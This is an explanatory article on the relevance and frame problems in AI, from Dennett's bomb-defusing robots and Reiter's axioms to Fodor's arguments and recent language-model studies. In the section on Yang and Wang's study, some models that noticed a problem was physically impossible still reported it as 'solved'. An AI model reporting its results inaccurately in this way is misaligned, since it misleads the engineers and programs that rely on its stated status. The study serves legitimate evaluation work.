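# The relevance problem in AI: how a system determines what matters in a situation

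## What the relevance problem asks

The relevance problem, in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, is the question of how a system finds the features of a situation that bear on its goal without examining all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that has to take a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The robot's database records where the cup is, how warm the room is, how its own arms are placed, the date, the colour of the tea-pot, and a vast number of other facts. If the robot's job is to make tea, taking out the cup matters because the robot can now fill it from the pot. If the job is to clean the cupboard, taking out the cup matters because it uncovers a patch of shelf. The movement and the facts in the database are the same in both cases, but the robot needs a different fact for each job.

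People judge what matters in a situation all day without effort, so it is easy to overlook that this ability needs explaining. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected a few million stored facts about objects and their uses to give a machine common sense, as Hubert Dreyfus recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). Dreyfus, a philosopher and a critic of the field since the 1960s, thought that storing the facts would be less difficult than determining which ones were relevant in a given situation. He called this second difficulty the relevance problem.

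Many writers call the relevance problem the "frame problem". This causes confusion because the name first referred to a narrower puzzle in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969), which was how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Lormand (1990) argued in *Framing the frame problem* that the philosophers' versions are only superficially similar to the original.

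### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known illustration comes from *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot called R1 whose only task is to look after itself. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans to pull the wagon out of the room and does so before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact stored but did not infer that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along, because its planning covered only the intended effect.

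The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of an action as well as the intended ones. Faced with the same room, R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. Every conclusion R1D1 reaches is true, but nothing in its design makes it consider the bomb before the walls, and it could go on drawing true but useless conclusions forever.

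So the third robot, R2D1, gets a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its task. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, adding each irrelevant one it finds to a list of things to ignore. The bomb goes off. R2D1 may have labelled every implication correctly, but it must look at each one to label it, so ignoring an implication takes as much work as considering it. Minsky, whom Dennett quotes, had made the same complaint about systems built on logic. Such a system, given extra axioms about relevance, still derives all the unwanted theorems, along with statements about how irrelevant they are.

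Dennett concluded that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen portion, without first reviewing all its knowledge to choose that portion.

Better information would not have saved R1D1. Dennett supposes that the robot knows the odds perfectly: a probability of 0.7864 that the wagon's wheels will make an audible noise, 0.5 that the door will open inwards, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. Only the last of these matters, but the robot couldn't tell that from the probabilities, since the absence of elephants is more certain and the noise of the wheels is less so. Dennett separates this problem from that of induction, which concerns what a thinker should expect given the evidence, because a robot could have all the right expectations and still fail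 to use the relevant one in time.

The relevance problem asks for an explanation of the ordinary, patchy, fairly quick success people have in working out what matters, not for an infallible robot. Dennett observes that people who have thought through how to get a piano up the stairs still run into obstacles they could have foreseen, and *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* argues that some versions of the problem look alarming only on implausible assumptions about how much human thinking achieves. Dennett also describes a way to test for this success, which is to change a fact and see whether the behaviour changes. Someone making a midnight snack would stop on learning that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive. A machine that finished the sandwich anyway would only be carrying out steps without regard to what matters, even if it made the sandwich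 well.

### Situation, feature, goal and context

A situation is the state of the world in which a system has to act, including the parts the system has not observed. A feature is anything true of that situation, so even one kitchen has more features than anyone could list. A goal is the outcome the system's actions are meant to bring about. A feature is relevant when it bears on reaching the goal, and much of the disagreement between theories of relevance is about what "bears on" means.

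Context is harder to define, but it consists of the goal and the surrounding circumstances that determine which features matter. The kitchen robot's goal is to make tea, but the number of guests, a cracked cup or a child at the table may each change what it should take into account. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, warns against treating phrases such as "appropriate to a given context" as harmless. A theory that describes an intelligent system as one that retrieves whatever is appropriate to the context only restates what it was meant to explain.

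Michael Wheeler, a philosopher of cognitive science, stated the problem in two parts in his book *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), in a passage that Dreyfus quotes. First, as the world changes, a system has to take account of the changes that matter, and of the unchanged things that matter, while ignoring the rest. Second, out of everything it believes, it has to retrieve from memory the beliefs that are relevant to what it is doing now, and revise them if necessary. Wheeler adds that the system must be "nonmagical", meaning that how it does this must be explained by a mechanism that an engineer could in principle build.

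The cupboard example illustrates both parts of the problem. When the robot lifts out the cup, the cup's location changes, and so does the location of any spoon resting in it. The teapot hasn't moved, but the robot still needs its position if it is about to pour. The robot also has to retrieve any stored information about hot water and full cups, without retrieving information about hinges and shelf paint.

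Wheeler later broadened the statement to cover action as well as belief, since deciding what to do depends on context just as much as deciding what to believe. The broader version also covers how a system decides to use, update or weight the information it has retrieved. Wheeler also divided the problem by how many contexts a system has to deal with. A machine that only makes tea has to act flexibly within one context. A household robot that may have to make tea, clean the cupboard or look for a lost earring must also cope with moving between contexts, when nobody can say in advance how many there will be. According to Wheeler, most AI researchers had avoided this by working in small closed worlds, where a designer can list every context that could arise and every factor that could matter within it. Outside such worlds, no designer can complete these lists because, as the philosopher Jerry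 Fodor argued, anything could turn out to be relevant.

### Rule-based systems and language models

The discussion is mostly about two kinds of machine. One is the rule-based system, which stores knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then draw this conclusion". The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Systems* gives an example from MYCIN, a 1970s medical program. If an organism is rod-shaped, anaerobic and negative on a laboratory test called a gram stain, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*. The person who wrote the rule already decided that these three features are relevant, so the program doesn't have to decide.

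McCarthy and Hayes had in mind a more ambitious "reasoning program" that stores its facts, its goals and its rules about how the world behaves as sentences in a logical language. The program looks for a strategy that it can prove will solve the problem and, if it finds one, carries it out. Dennett's R1D1 is a caricature of such a program.

A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers set those values by training it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They don't write out its facts one by one or write rules for which features matter in which context. Whatever the model has learned about relevance is spread across the trained values and can be seen only in how it responds. Developers can also connect a model to tools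 such as a search engine and let it work in steps, and they usually call a model used this way an agent.

A researcher can ask a language model the question in words. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave thirteen models ten facts about a city and asked which facts affected the choice of a route to the library. The facts included an old café on the street, a broken-down car, a shopping mall handing out ice cream, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, vehicle inspections that were delaying the trains, and mimosa in bloom. Oka then added that the path near the café was closed and that the user wanted to take a train to a museum after the library. The train delays, which were irrelevant to a walk to the library, now matter because the user also plans to take a train.

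Oka ran five trials per model and scored the answers on six criteria, including selecting relevant information and adapting to the new facts. Several of the closed commercial models of early 2025 scored consistently high, while the smaller open models' scores varied considerably. The task was in one respect easier than that of the robot at the cupboard, because Oka had already reduced the city to ten facts, few enough for a model to go through them all.

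### Noticing, ignoring, weighting and stopping

A single score also doesn't show which abilities a system has. Dealing with relevance takes several, and a system can have one without the others. It has to notice relevant facts, which R1 failed to do with the bomb. It has to ignore irrelevant facts, so that they neither use up its time nor distort its answer. It has to give each fact it notices the right weight in the decision. And it has to stop looking for more facts at the right point.

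R1D1 lost time because it could not ignore irrelevant things. In language models, irrelevant material can also reduce accuracy. Shi and colleagues built the GSM-IC benchmark by adding irrelevant sentences to grade-school mathematics problems. According to *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), the additions substantially reduced the accuracy of the models they tested. The problems were otherwise unchanged, so the models' arithmetic cannot explain the drop. However, the benchmark covers little beyond arithmetic.

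Noticing and weighting are easy to confuse, because a system that acts wrongly looks from outside as if it had missed something. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, found a way to tell them apart. They wrote thirty pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and a flawed version in which one changed figure or assumption made the problem physically impossible. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. According to the other data, the left end lifts by 3.49 millimetres, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts this end 2.84 millimetres lower than before. Haiku 4.5, one of the developer Anthropic's smaller models, accepted the reading and based its answer on it. Fable 5.1, a newer and stronger Anthropic model, wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem,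 set it aside, calculated the lift-off and marked the problem as solved.

The second kind of reply was typical of the recent models' mistakes. Three of them gave ninety replies to impossible problems and failed to reject the problem in twelve. In eleven of those twelve, the model pointed out what was wrong and worked through a repaired version, but still gave the impossible problem's status as "solved". A program that reads only the final status will miss the warning that an engineer would see by reading the whole reply.

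Part of the gap may come from the reply format, which offered a choice between "solved" and "cannot solve". Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four then rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones.

R2D1 lacked the ability to know when to stop. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It has no trivial answer, since one useless search result is weak evidence that the next will be useless too. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents that answered questions using a search tool. In some runs, they made the tool return only paragraphs that belonged to other questions. The agents judged these results useless 97 to 100 per cent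 of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7 per cent of questions. Otherwise, they mostly kept searching until they had used all eight of their allowed actions.

The agents gained little from the extra searching. When Zhang and colleagues made Haiku 4.5 answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of 284 questions right, whereas unaided it had answered only one of them. Writing the stopping rule into the agents' instructions helped some of them a little. The agents reliably stopped when the evidence warranted it only if the surrounding software counted useless results and forced them to answer after five in a row.

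## The frame problem in logic and what its solution leaves open

McCarthy and Hayes came across the logical frame problem while trying to prove that if one person looks up another's number and dials it, the two will end up in conversation. The proof failed because their axioms (the sentences a proof takes as given) did not guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after using the phone book, or that the other person would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add both facts by hand.

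A smaller example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has only two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. A robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules for painting and moving. The painting rule gives A's colour straight after the painting, and the moving rule doesn't cover colour. Both rules would still be true if A had turned green on the way to the garden. A deduction has to hold in every case that fits the premises, so we can't deduce that A is still blue.

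The obvious repair is to add rules about what each action leaves alone, which logicians call frame axioms:

- If x has colour c, it still has colour c after Move(x, p).
- If x is at position p, it is still there after Paint(x, c).

With the axiom about moving, it follows that A is still blue in the garden. If the robot instead moves A to the garden first and then paints it, the axiom about painting lets us conclude that A is still in the garden.

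Two actions and two properties need only two frame axioms, but the number grows quickly. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a robot with 50 actions and 200 properties needs close to 50 × 200 = 10,000 axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, put the number at about twice that, because they count separate axioms for a property staying true and staying false. They point out that making linguini, walking the dog and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada also leave an object's colour unchanged, and each of these actions would need its own axiom. The designer has to think of every axiom, and the program has to reason with all of them.

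### The default that things stay the same

People seem to assume that a property stays the same unless they have evidence that something changed it, rather than store thousands of facts about what linguini leaves unchanged. This assumption is called default persistence, or the common sense law of inertia.

Classical logic cannot express a default because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A default must allow a conclusion to be withdrawn when new information reveals an exception. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a student who usually meets an adviser on Thursdays. The student concludes that they will meet next Thursday, then drops that conclusion on learning that the adviser will be out of town. Similarly, moving an object normally does not change its colour, but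 it does if a robot moves the object into a pot of paint. A designer could write that exception into the rule, but nobody can list all the exceptions beforehand.

Logicians therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. In the 1980s, McCarthy proposed that a fact persists through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event, and that the program assumes as few abnormalities as the axioms allow. This seems to directly express the idea that facts persist by default.

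Hanks and McDermott of Yale tried it on a short story now known as the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots Fred. According to the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun kills Fred, which makes his being alive abnormal with respect to the shot. No axiom makes anything abnormal with respect to waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die.

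That outcome contains one abnormality, at the shot. The axioms also allow an outcome in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, the shot does nothing, and Fred survives. This outcome also contains one abnormality, at the wait instead of the shot. Neither outcome has an unnecessary abnormality, so both count as minimal. A conclusion follows only if it holds in both, so we can't conclude whether Fred is alive or dead at the end.

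One suggested fix was to prefer outcomes in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which rules out the unloading. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this gave the right answer here but noted that it might not if several years passed before the shot, since one could then reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also objected that the answer now came from the added preference rather than from the logic. The logic was supposed to provide a general way of reasoning by default, but researchers had to know the right answer first and then find a rule that selected it.

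### One axiom for each property

Raymond Reiter, a logician at the University of Toronto, published a solution in 1991 that stays within classical logic. Instead of writing an axiom for each pair of action and property, the designer writes one successor state axiom for each property, covering everything that can change it. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, derives the one for colour. In the version below, Colour(x, c, s) means that x has colour c in situation s, a is any action, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing a in s:

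Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (d ≠ c ∧ a = Paint(x, d))]

In words, x has colour c after an action if and only if either the action was painting x colour c, or x already had colour c and the action was not painting it some other colour.

The derivation starts from the ordinary effect rule that painting x in colour c gives it colour c. The designer then assumes that nothing else changes an object's colour. It follows that if an object was blue and no longer is, someone must have painted it another colour. Combining the effect rule with this assumption gives the axiom. Because a stands for any action, the axiom covers moving, cooking and elections without naming them. In the example, moving A to the garden is not painting, so the second half of the axiom applies and A stays blue.

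The robot with 50 actions and 200 properties now needs 200 successor state axioms, plus 50 axioms stating when each action is possible. That makes 250, compared with as many as 20,000 frame axioms by Brachman and Levesque's count. The total excludes the axioms stating that differently named actions are different, which have to cover 1,225 pairs of actions, but the saving is still large. The successor state axioms also stay short as long as few actions affect each property.

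Reiter's method gives the right answer in the Yale case too. The axiom for "loaded" lists the actions that unload a gun, and waiting is not one of them, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired.

The solution assumes that the list of causes is complete. Suppose the designer later remembers the pot of paint. Adding a rule that moving an object into the pot changes the object's colour would contradict the existing axiom, which allows only painting to do that. A person who learned of such an exception would revise the conclusion unaided, but here the designer has to rewrite the axiom.

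### Why the logical problem counts as largely solved

Reiter described his solution as one that works "sometimes". Soutchanski explains that the basic version covers simple actions that happen one at a time, have definite results and take no particular length of time. It does not cover tossing a coin or filling a bath.

Researchers have since extended the method and developed others. One of these returns to the frame default, a rule that Reiter proposed in 1980. Under this rule, if a person is in the room before an action, and assuming that they are still there afterwards is consistent with everything else, the system concludes that they are. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the Yale paper made this rule look hopeless, although Hanks and McDermott had not tested it. They had instead translated McCarthy's abnormalities into Reiter's logic and found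 the same two outcomes. Programs that could reason with the frame default became available later, and by 2001 a version of the rule was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space after several parts of its control system had failed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the logical frame problem "more-or-less solved". Existing solutions are good enough for people who build logic-based systems, though improvements continue to appear.

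However, a short list of axioms does not by itself make a program fast. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the problem of representing what stays the same from the problem of inferring it. A program with 200 successor state axioms may have to apply all 200 after an action that changes one property, to infer that the other 199 are unchanged.

Most rule-based programs avoid this work by using what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program keeps a description of the world in memory, changes the entries that an action affects and does not check the rest. McCarthy and Hayes had made a similar proposal in 1969, which was to attach a set of properties to a "frame" and state only which ones an action changes, much as a line of code can change one variable without mentioning the others.

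Letting sleeping dogs lie is efficient, but it works only if the program already has a correct list of the entries to change. When the robot takes the tea-cup out of the cupboard, it updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon's entry doesn't change, so the robot's memory still places it in the cupboard. The strategy includes no method for finding everything an action changes.

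### What the designer supplies

In all these solutions, a designer lists the actions, the properties worth recording and the effects of each action on each property. The robot then works from those lists. In the painting example, the designer had already decided that colour and position were worth recording and that the smell of the paint was not.

The solutions also do not determine which of the resulting facts matter. With Reiter's axioms, Dennett's R1D1 could deduce more quickly that the walls keep their colour, but it would still have no reason to consider the bomb first. Even a complete solution to the logical frame problem would specify everything that is true after an action without giving the robot a way to choose among those truths.

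The lists are also hard to complete, partly because actions have indirect effects, which also depend on how things are connected. For example, the spoon travels with the cup. Accounting for these effects is called the ramification problem. In the Shuttle program, flipping a switch directly affected only the switch, and the other effects followed from rules describing the control system. Reiter's basic method requires the designer to work out indirect effects beforehand and write them in as if they were direct, which Soutchanski calls a strong assumption.

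Another reason is that most actions depend on more conditions than anyone can list, which is known as the qualification problem. In an example from Brachman and Levesque, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing else, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. That is enough for an exercise, but in a real kitchen the object could be stuck to the table or too hot to touch. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can go on adding requirements. Soutchanski's tutorial ignores "minor" qualifications, but deciding which ones are minor requires a judgement of relevance.

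### Fodor's fridgeons

Default persistence relies on the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor argued in 1987 that this is true only if one describes the world using the right properties. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Under this definition, switching the fridge off changes every particle in the universe, because each one stops being a fridgeon.

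The logic can handle this, since a single axiom can state what the switch does to fridgeons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Fodor was questioning the justification for the default assumption that most things stay the same. Whether that assumption is true depends on which properties one counts, and neither logic nor the default determines which to count.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about induction in 1954. A thing is "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date was both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". People expect green emeralds because they treat green as the natural property to project into the future, but the observations alone do not justify that choice.

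Fridgeons are not a practical worry when building a robot, because the engineer would leave them out of its database. But a general rule for leaving out such properties is hard to state, because some useful properties behave in much the same way. When a robot walks out of the kitchen, "in the same room as the robot" changes for every object there, and a robot that fetches things may well need that property. It differs from being a fridgeon because it bears on something the robot has to do. Default persistence therefore cannot explain how a system finds the relevant properties, since someone has to choose suitable properties before the default is useful.

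### Errors in language models

Language models, which have no successor state axioms, can still lose track of what an action changes. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) studied this with three models from 2024: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each model received descriptions of simple worlds, such as blocks on a table or crates and trucks, with sequences of up to 19 actions, and answered questions about the results.

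Wu and Liu also tested a method for improving the answers. The model first extracts the starting state, the actions and the question. The system then calls the model once for each action, giving it the current state and a description of how actions work in that world, and the model returns the new state of every object. The model answers the question only after the last action. In one world, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the effects of actions rose from 45.5 to 91.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3's from 52.2 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o-mini often gained less and sometimes did worse.

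When they read through the wrong answers, Wu and Liu found errors that they connected with the three classical problems:

| Classical problem | Error in the models' answers |
|---|---|
| Frame problem | After an action, the model changes the state of an unrelated object, or fails to change the state of a related one |
| Ramification problem | The model moves the top block of a stack to the table but does not record that the block underneath now has nothing on it |
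| Qualification problem | The model overlooks that an action's conditions are already met, or invents an extra condition and rejects a possible action |

The invented conditions were especially common in GPT-4o-mini. Wu and Liu do not give counts for the errors, and much stronger models have appeared since, so their list is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes models make than of how often current models make them.

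The match with the classical problems is also loose. The logical frame problem was a difficulty for people writing axioms, who needed a short way to state what stays the same. A model that changes the colour of the wrong block has lost track of the blocks, and one that fails to update a related object has missed an effect that the original two rules about painting and moving already covered. The qualification problem is an even weaker match, because it arises when nobody can list every condition. Wu and Liu's system gave the models a description that included the conditions, and the models failed to apply it. The ramification error is the closest match, since the block underneath becomes clear only as a consequence of the move.

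The result most directly about relevance comes from Visitall, a world whose starting description lists every connection between locations. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the whole state of that world fell from 80 to 53 per cent when it used the step-by-step method. Wu and Liu suspect that the long list made it harder for the model to pick out the facts it needed to update, though they did not test this by shortening the list.

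## Why no boundary can be drawn in advance

Fodor had done as much as anyone to develop the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a form of computation. His claim that anything could turn out to be relevant is part of his later argument that this theory could not explain ordinary reasoning.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that part of the mind avoids the relevance problem. In his view, specialised systems called modules handle tasks such as seeing and parsing sentences, and each module can use only a small store of information, so it has little to search through. People still see a visual illusion when they know it is one, as the psychologist Steven Pinker notes in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), which suggests that part of the visual system has no access to that knowledge. But when people work out what to believe or do, they can draw on anything they know.

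Fodor developed the argument over several books. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a person works out what to believe, any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
2. How much a belief bears on a question depends on the person's whole set of beliefs.
3. Each step of a computation responds only to local properties of the representations it handles, such as which symbols a sentence contains and in what order.
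4. So computation cannot settle beliefs the way people do, in the time people take.

Fodor called the first property isotropy and the second "being Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that beliefs are tested against the evidence as a group, not one at a time. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, trace both to Fodor's 1983 book.

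The third premise comes from Fodor's definition of computation, which *The Mind Almost Works That Way* gives as a causal process driven by syntax, or the form of the symbols. For example, a program that stores "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" can derive "the match is off" by matching the symbols in those two sentences. It needs no other sentence in its database, and it would go through the same steps if the symbols meant something else.

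### Goldenrod at the racetrack

The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998) gives an example of how a remote fact can become decisive. To predict how a jockey will do, one normally looks at the jockey's record and ignores the plants growing beside the track. But if the jockey is allergic to goldenrod, goldenrod growing at the track may determine the result.

Nobody listing the facts relevant to a horse race would think to include the plants. After hearing the story, we can add a rule about allergies, but the next race may depend on a forecast of rain and a horse that shies at umbrellas. Doug Lenat, who led a long project to write down common sense for machines, tried to state explicit rules of relevance. According to the University of Houston notes, the attempt failed after more than 1,000 rules. Dreyfus thought any such rules would need further rules about when to apply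 them.

The example also supports the second premise, because neither the goldenrod nor a rider's allergy to it matters without the other. A robot that judged the relevance of each fact separately, as Dennett's R2D1 did, could reasonably discard both.

The robot would have to check combinations of facts to be sure of catching such cases. This case depends on three facts, which are that the goldenrod is there, the jockey is allergic to it, and the jockey is riding today. Minsky expected common sense to need more than a million facts. Even a robot with just a million has about 170 million billion groups of three, and checking them all at a billion groups a second would take more than five years.

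The chain of connections can also be much longer. In an example Pinker uses to explain the view he is criticising, someone's definition of art may depend on whether all cultures have art. That may depend on how old art is, which depends on radiocarbon dating of cave paintings. A discovery about radioactive decay could therefore change that person's definition of art, even though physics has no rule about art.

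However, the first premise is only about what could matter given suitable background beliefs. It doesn't imply that goldenrod often matters, and someone who bet on horses for years without looking at a plant would probably lose very little by it. So isotropy rules out a fixed list that is certain to be complete, but not a short list that is right most of the time.

Pinker suggests that people might keep their lists short by dividing the world into a few domains, such as physical objects, living things, minds and artefacts, and asking different questions in each. They consider a rock's size and shape to predict how it will bounce, and a neighbour's opinions and wants to predict what the neighbour will do. This spares them a huge number of useless thoughts, such as what opinions a rock has.

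The goldenrod is a difficult case for this proposal because it connects a plant, a rider's body and a sporting contest. Fodor also objected that something has to pass each problem to the right module. *The Mind Almost Works That Way* explains this "input problem" with a mind that has two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for squares. Whatever sorts the shapes must handle both, so it has to be less specialised than either module.

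### When to stop thinking

If anything could be relevant, a bettor who has considered the jockey's record, the horse's form and the state of the ground will always have something else to check. Isotropy therefore leads to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. A robot that updates only the beliefs affected by its actions faces this problem after every action, because it has to determine when it has updated everything that the action changed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

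An engineer can easily make the robot stop thinking after, say, ten seconds, but it may not have thought of the bomb by then. A more sensible rule would be to stop when further thought is unlikely to be worth the time. To apply that rule, the robot needs to estimate how useful the facts it hasn't looked at would be.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, ask how a mind that cannot know beforehand what will be relevant can have expectations of relevance that are better than arbitrary. People evidently do have such expectations. A bettor, for example, looks up the jockey's record first and would be surprised to learn anything useful from the colour of the grandstand.

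### Local steps and global effects

In 2000, Fodor argued that computation could not determine what is relevant even with unlimited time. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there. Yet the sentence "no wind tomorrow" has the same form in both cases. Fodor reasoned that if computation responds only to a sentence's form, adding this sentence should complicate every plan by the same amount, which it does not.

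Ludwig and Schneider reply that Fodor has confused what a sentence contributes with the result of adding it. In one of his own examples, which they borrow, adding "John loves Mary" to a text makes the number of words even if it was odd and odd if it was even. The sentence contributes three words each time, and the result differs because the texts differ. Similarly, an extra gram of matter barely changes the size of the Moon but could make an enormous difference to a star on the brink of collapse.

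A result can depend on the whole context even though each part has the same properties in every context. For the trip to Chicago, a program could store wind as a requirement of sailing and compare each plan's requirements with the forecast. Pinker remarks that even "the stupidest reasoning system" would test for wind before sailing but not before driving.

This answers Fodor's argument of 2000 well, but it does not help with the goldenrod, because no programmer has made the program check the plants before a race. It checks the wind because a programmer knew that sailing depends on it.

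Ludwig and Schneider accept that the relevance problem survives their criticism, but they regard it as an empirical puzzle that further research may solve. Fodor's 2000 argument was meant to show that such research would be futile. If Ludwig and Schneider are right, Fodor has identified something that computational theories have not yet explained, but he has not proved that they never will.

The puzzle also arises for non-computational theories of thinking. Even if thinking is not computation, we would still want to know how the bettor came to think of the goldenrod, and saying that it happened by some other process would not explain it.

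### Search engines

One objection to Fodor is that a system can have access to everything it knows without looking through it all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of searching the web for "banana" and "mandolin". A search engine can find every page that mentions both, out of several billion, in a fraction of a second because it has already built an index of the pages containing each word. When someone enters the two words, the engine only has to compare two lists.

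People can use an index to find a fact once they know what to look for. Someone who searched for the jockey's name together with "goldenrod" might learn of the allergy, but they would first have to recognize that goldenrod might matter, which is the difficult part. In the encyclopedia's example, it is similarly unclear how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

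*Global abductive inference and authoritative sources* (2002) has a stronger version of the objection, based on a search method by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. His method uses the links between web pages as well as their words. A page scores highly as an authority if good collections of links point to it, and a collection of links scores highly if it points to good authorities. The computer recalculates each set of scores from the other until both stabilize. A search for car makers can therefore find a manufacturer's home page that never uses the words "car maker". The paper proposes that the brain could use a similar structure to find, quickly and with little computation, the knowledge most likely to be relevant to a given input.

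This goes well beyond looking up words, and it may explain a good deal of everyday success, since what mattered last time often matters again. But the method works on the web because people made the links by judging which pages were worth pointing to. A brain would have to build its own links, presumably from experience. Those links would reflect what has occurred together in the past, and the bettor may never have had reason to connect a plant with a race.

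### People miss things too

Another objection is that Fodor expects too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that novice chess players overlook the consequences of their moves even though they can see the whole board. Dietrich and Fields say that Fodor's argument also relies on a notion of ideal rationality. If people don't meet that ideal, a theory of how they think doesn't have to explain how they could.

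Many of Fodor's examples came from science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere. Pinker objects that science is the work of thousands of people over centuries, who have instruments and journals and correct one another's mistakes, while someone using common sense works alone and has a few seconds. Histories of science also tend to leave out the false starts. *On Fodor's Problem* likewise finds no reason to think that one person's thinking can do what science does, though it adds that this makes the problem more tractable but does not eliminate it.

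Fodor replied that the structure of human cognition is unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker calls this a non sequitur, because his objection was about the difference between one mind and a whole community, a difference that exists in any century. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* argues that everyday thinking does resemble scientific inference, but not precisely in the way Fodor claimed. The goldenrod example seems to support a modest version of this view, since one person at a racetrack can connect the plant with the allergy without help from a research community.

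Pointing out that people also make mistakes lowers the standard a system must meet, but it doesn't explain why people usually succeed. One possible explanation is that they use heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually work but sometimes fail. According to the encyclopedia, Fodor replies that a heuristic draws a boundary around the facts to consider, so we still need to know how to draw that boundary in the right place.

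Fodor added that choosing a heuristic can be as hard as the original problem. An investor deciding whether to invest in potato futures, which are contracts to trade potatoes later at a price fixed now, could do whatever Jones advises. But whether to trust Jones is also an open-ended question, because any of the investor's other beliefs about Jones might matter.

Pinker replies that real investors are not that careful. During the dot-com bubble, they followed the crowd, their brothers-in-law, strangers with confident voices on the telephone, and glossy brochures. If a confident voice is enough to make an investor trust Jones, the investor never has to decide which heuristic to use, so Fodor's regress doesn't start. The investor will sometimes lose money as a result. This seems a realistic account of how people choose their shortcuts, but it does not explain why the cues they respond to are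 good as often as they are.

### Few facts and the right facts

Many of these disagreements come from mixing up two questions. The computational question is how a system can consider few enough facts to finish in time. The epistemological question is how those facts come to be the right ones.

The first question has easy answers. If R1D1 considered only the ten facts most recently added to its database, it would decide almost immediately. But unless one of those facts was about the bomb, it would pull the wagon out with the bomb on it. Time limits and indexes also help mainly with speed. To answer the epistemological question, we would have to explain why the small set of facts the robot considers usually includes the one about the bomb.

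How hard it is for a system to find the relevant facts depends on how strict the standard is. If the system must be sure it has missed nothing relevant, then people can't do it either, except in small closed problems. Scientists sometimes take decades to discover that one fact bears on another. Fodor's pessimism is easiest to justify under this strict standard, but people's everyday success doesn't meet it, and so is no evidence that they have an ability computation can't reproduce.

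On a looser reading, the set only has to be good enough for the task. People manage this, probably partly because of how memory is organised. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen looks for the salt near the stove and usually finds it there. This heuristic works only because whoever arranged the kitchen kept the salt close to where people cook. If the contents of the cupboards had been shuffled at random, the cook could check near the stove just as quickly but would rarely find the salt.

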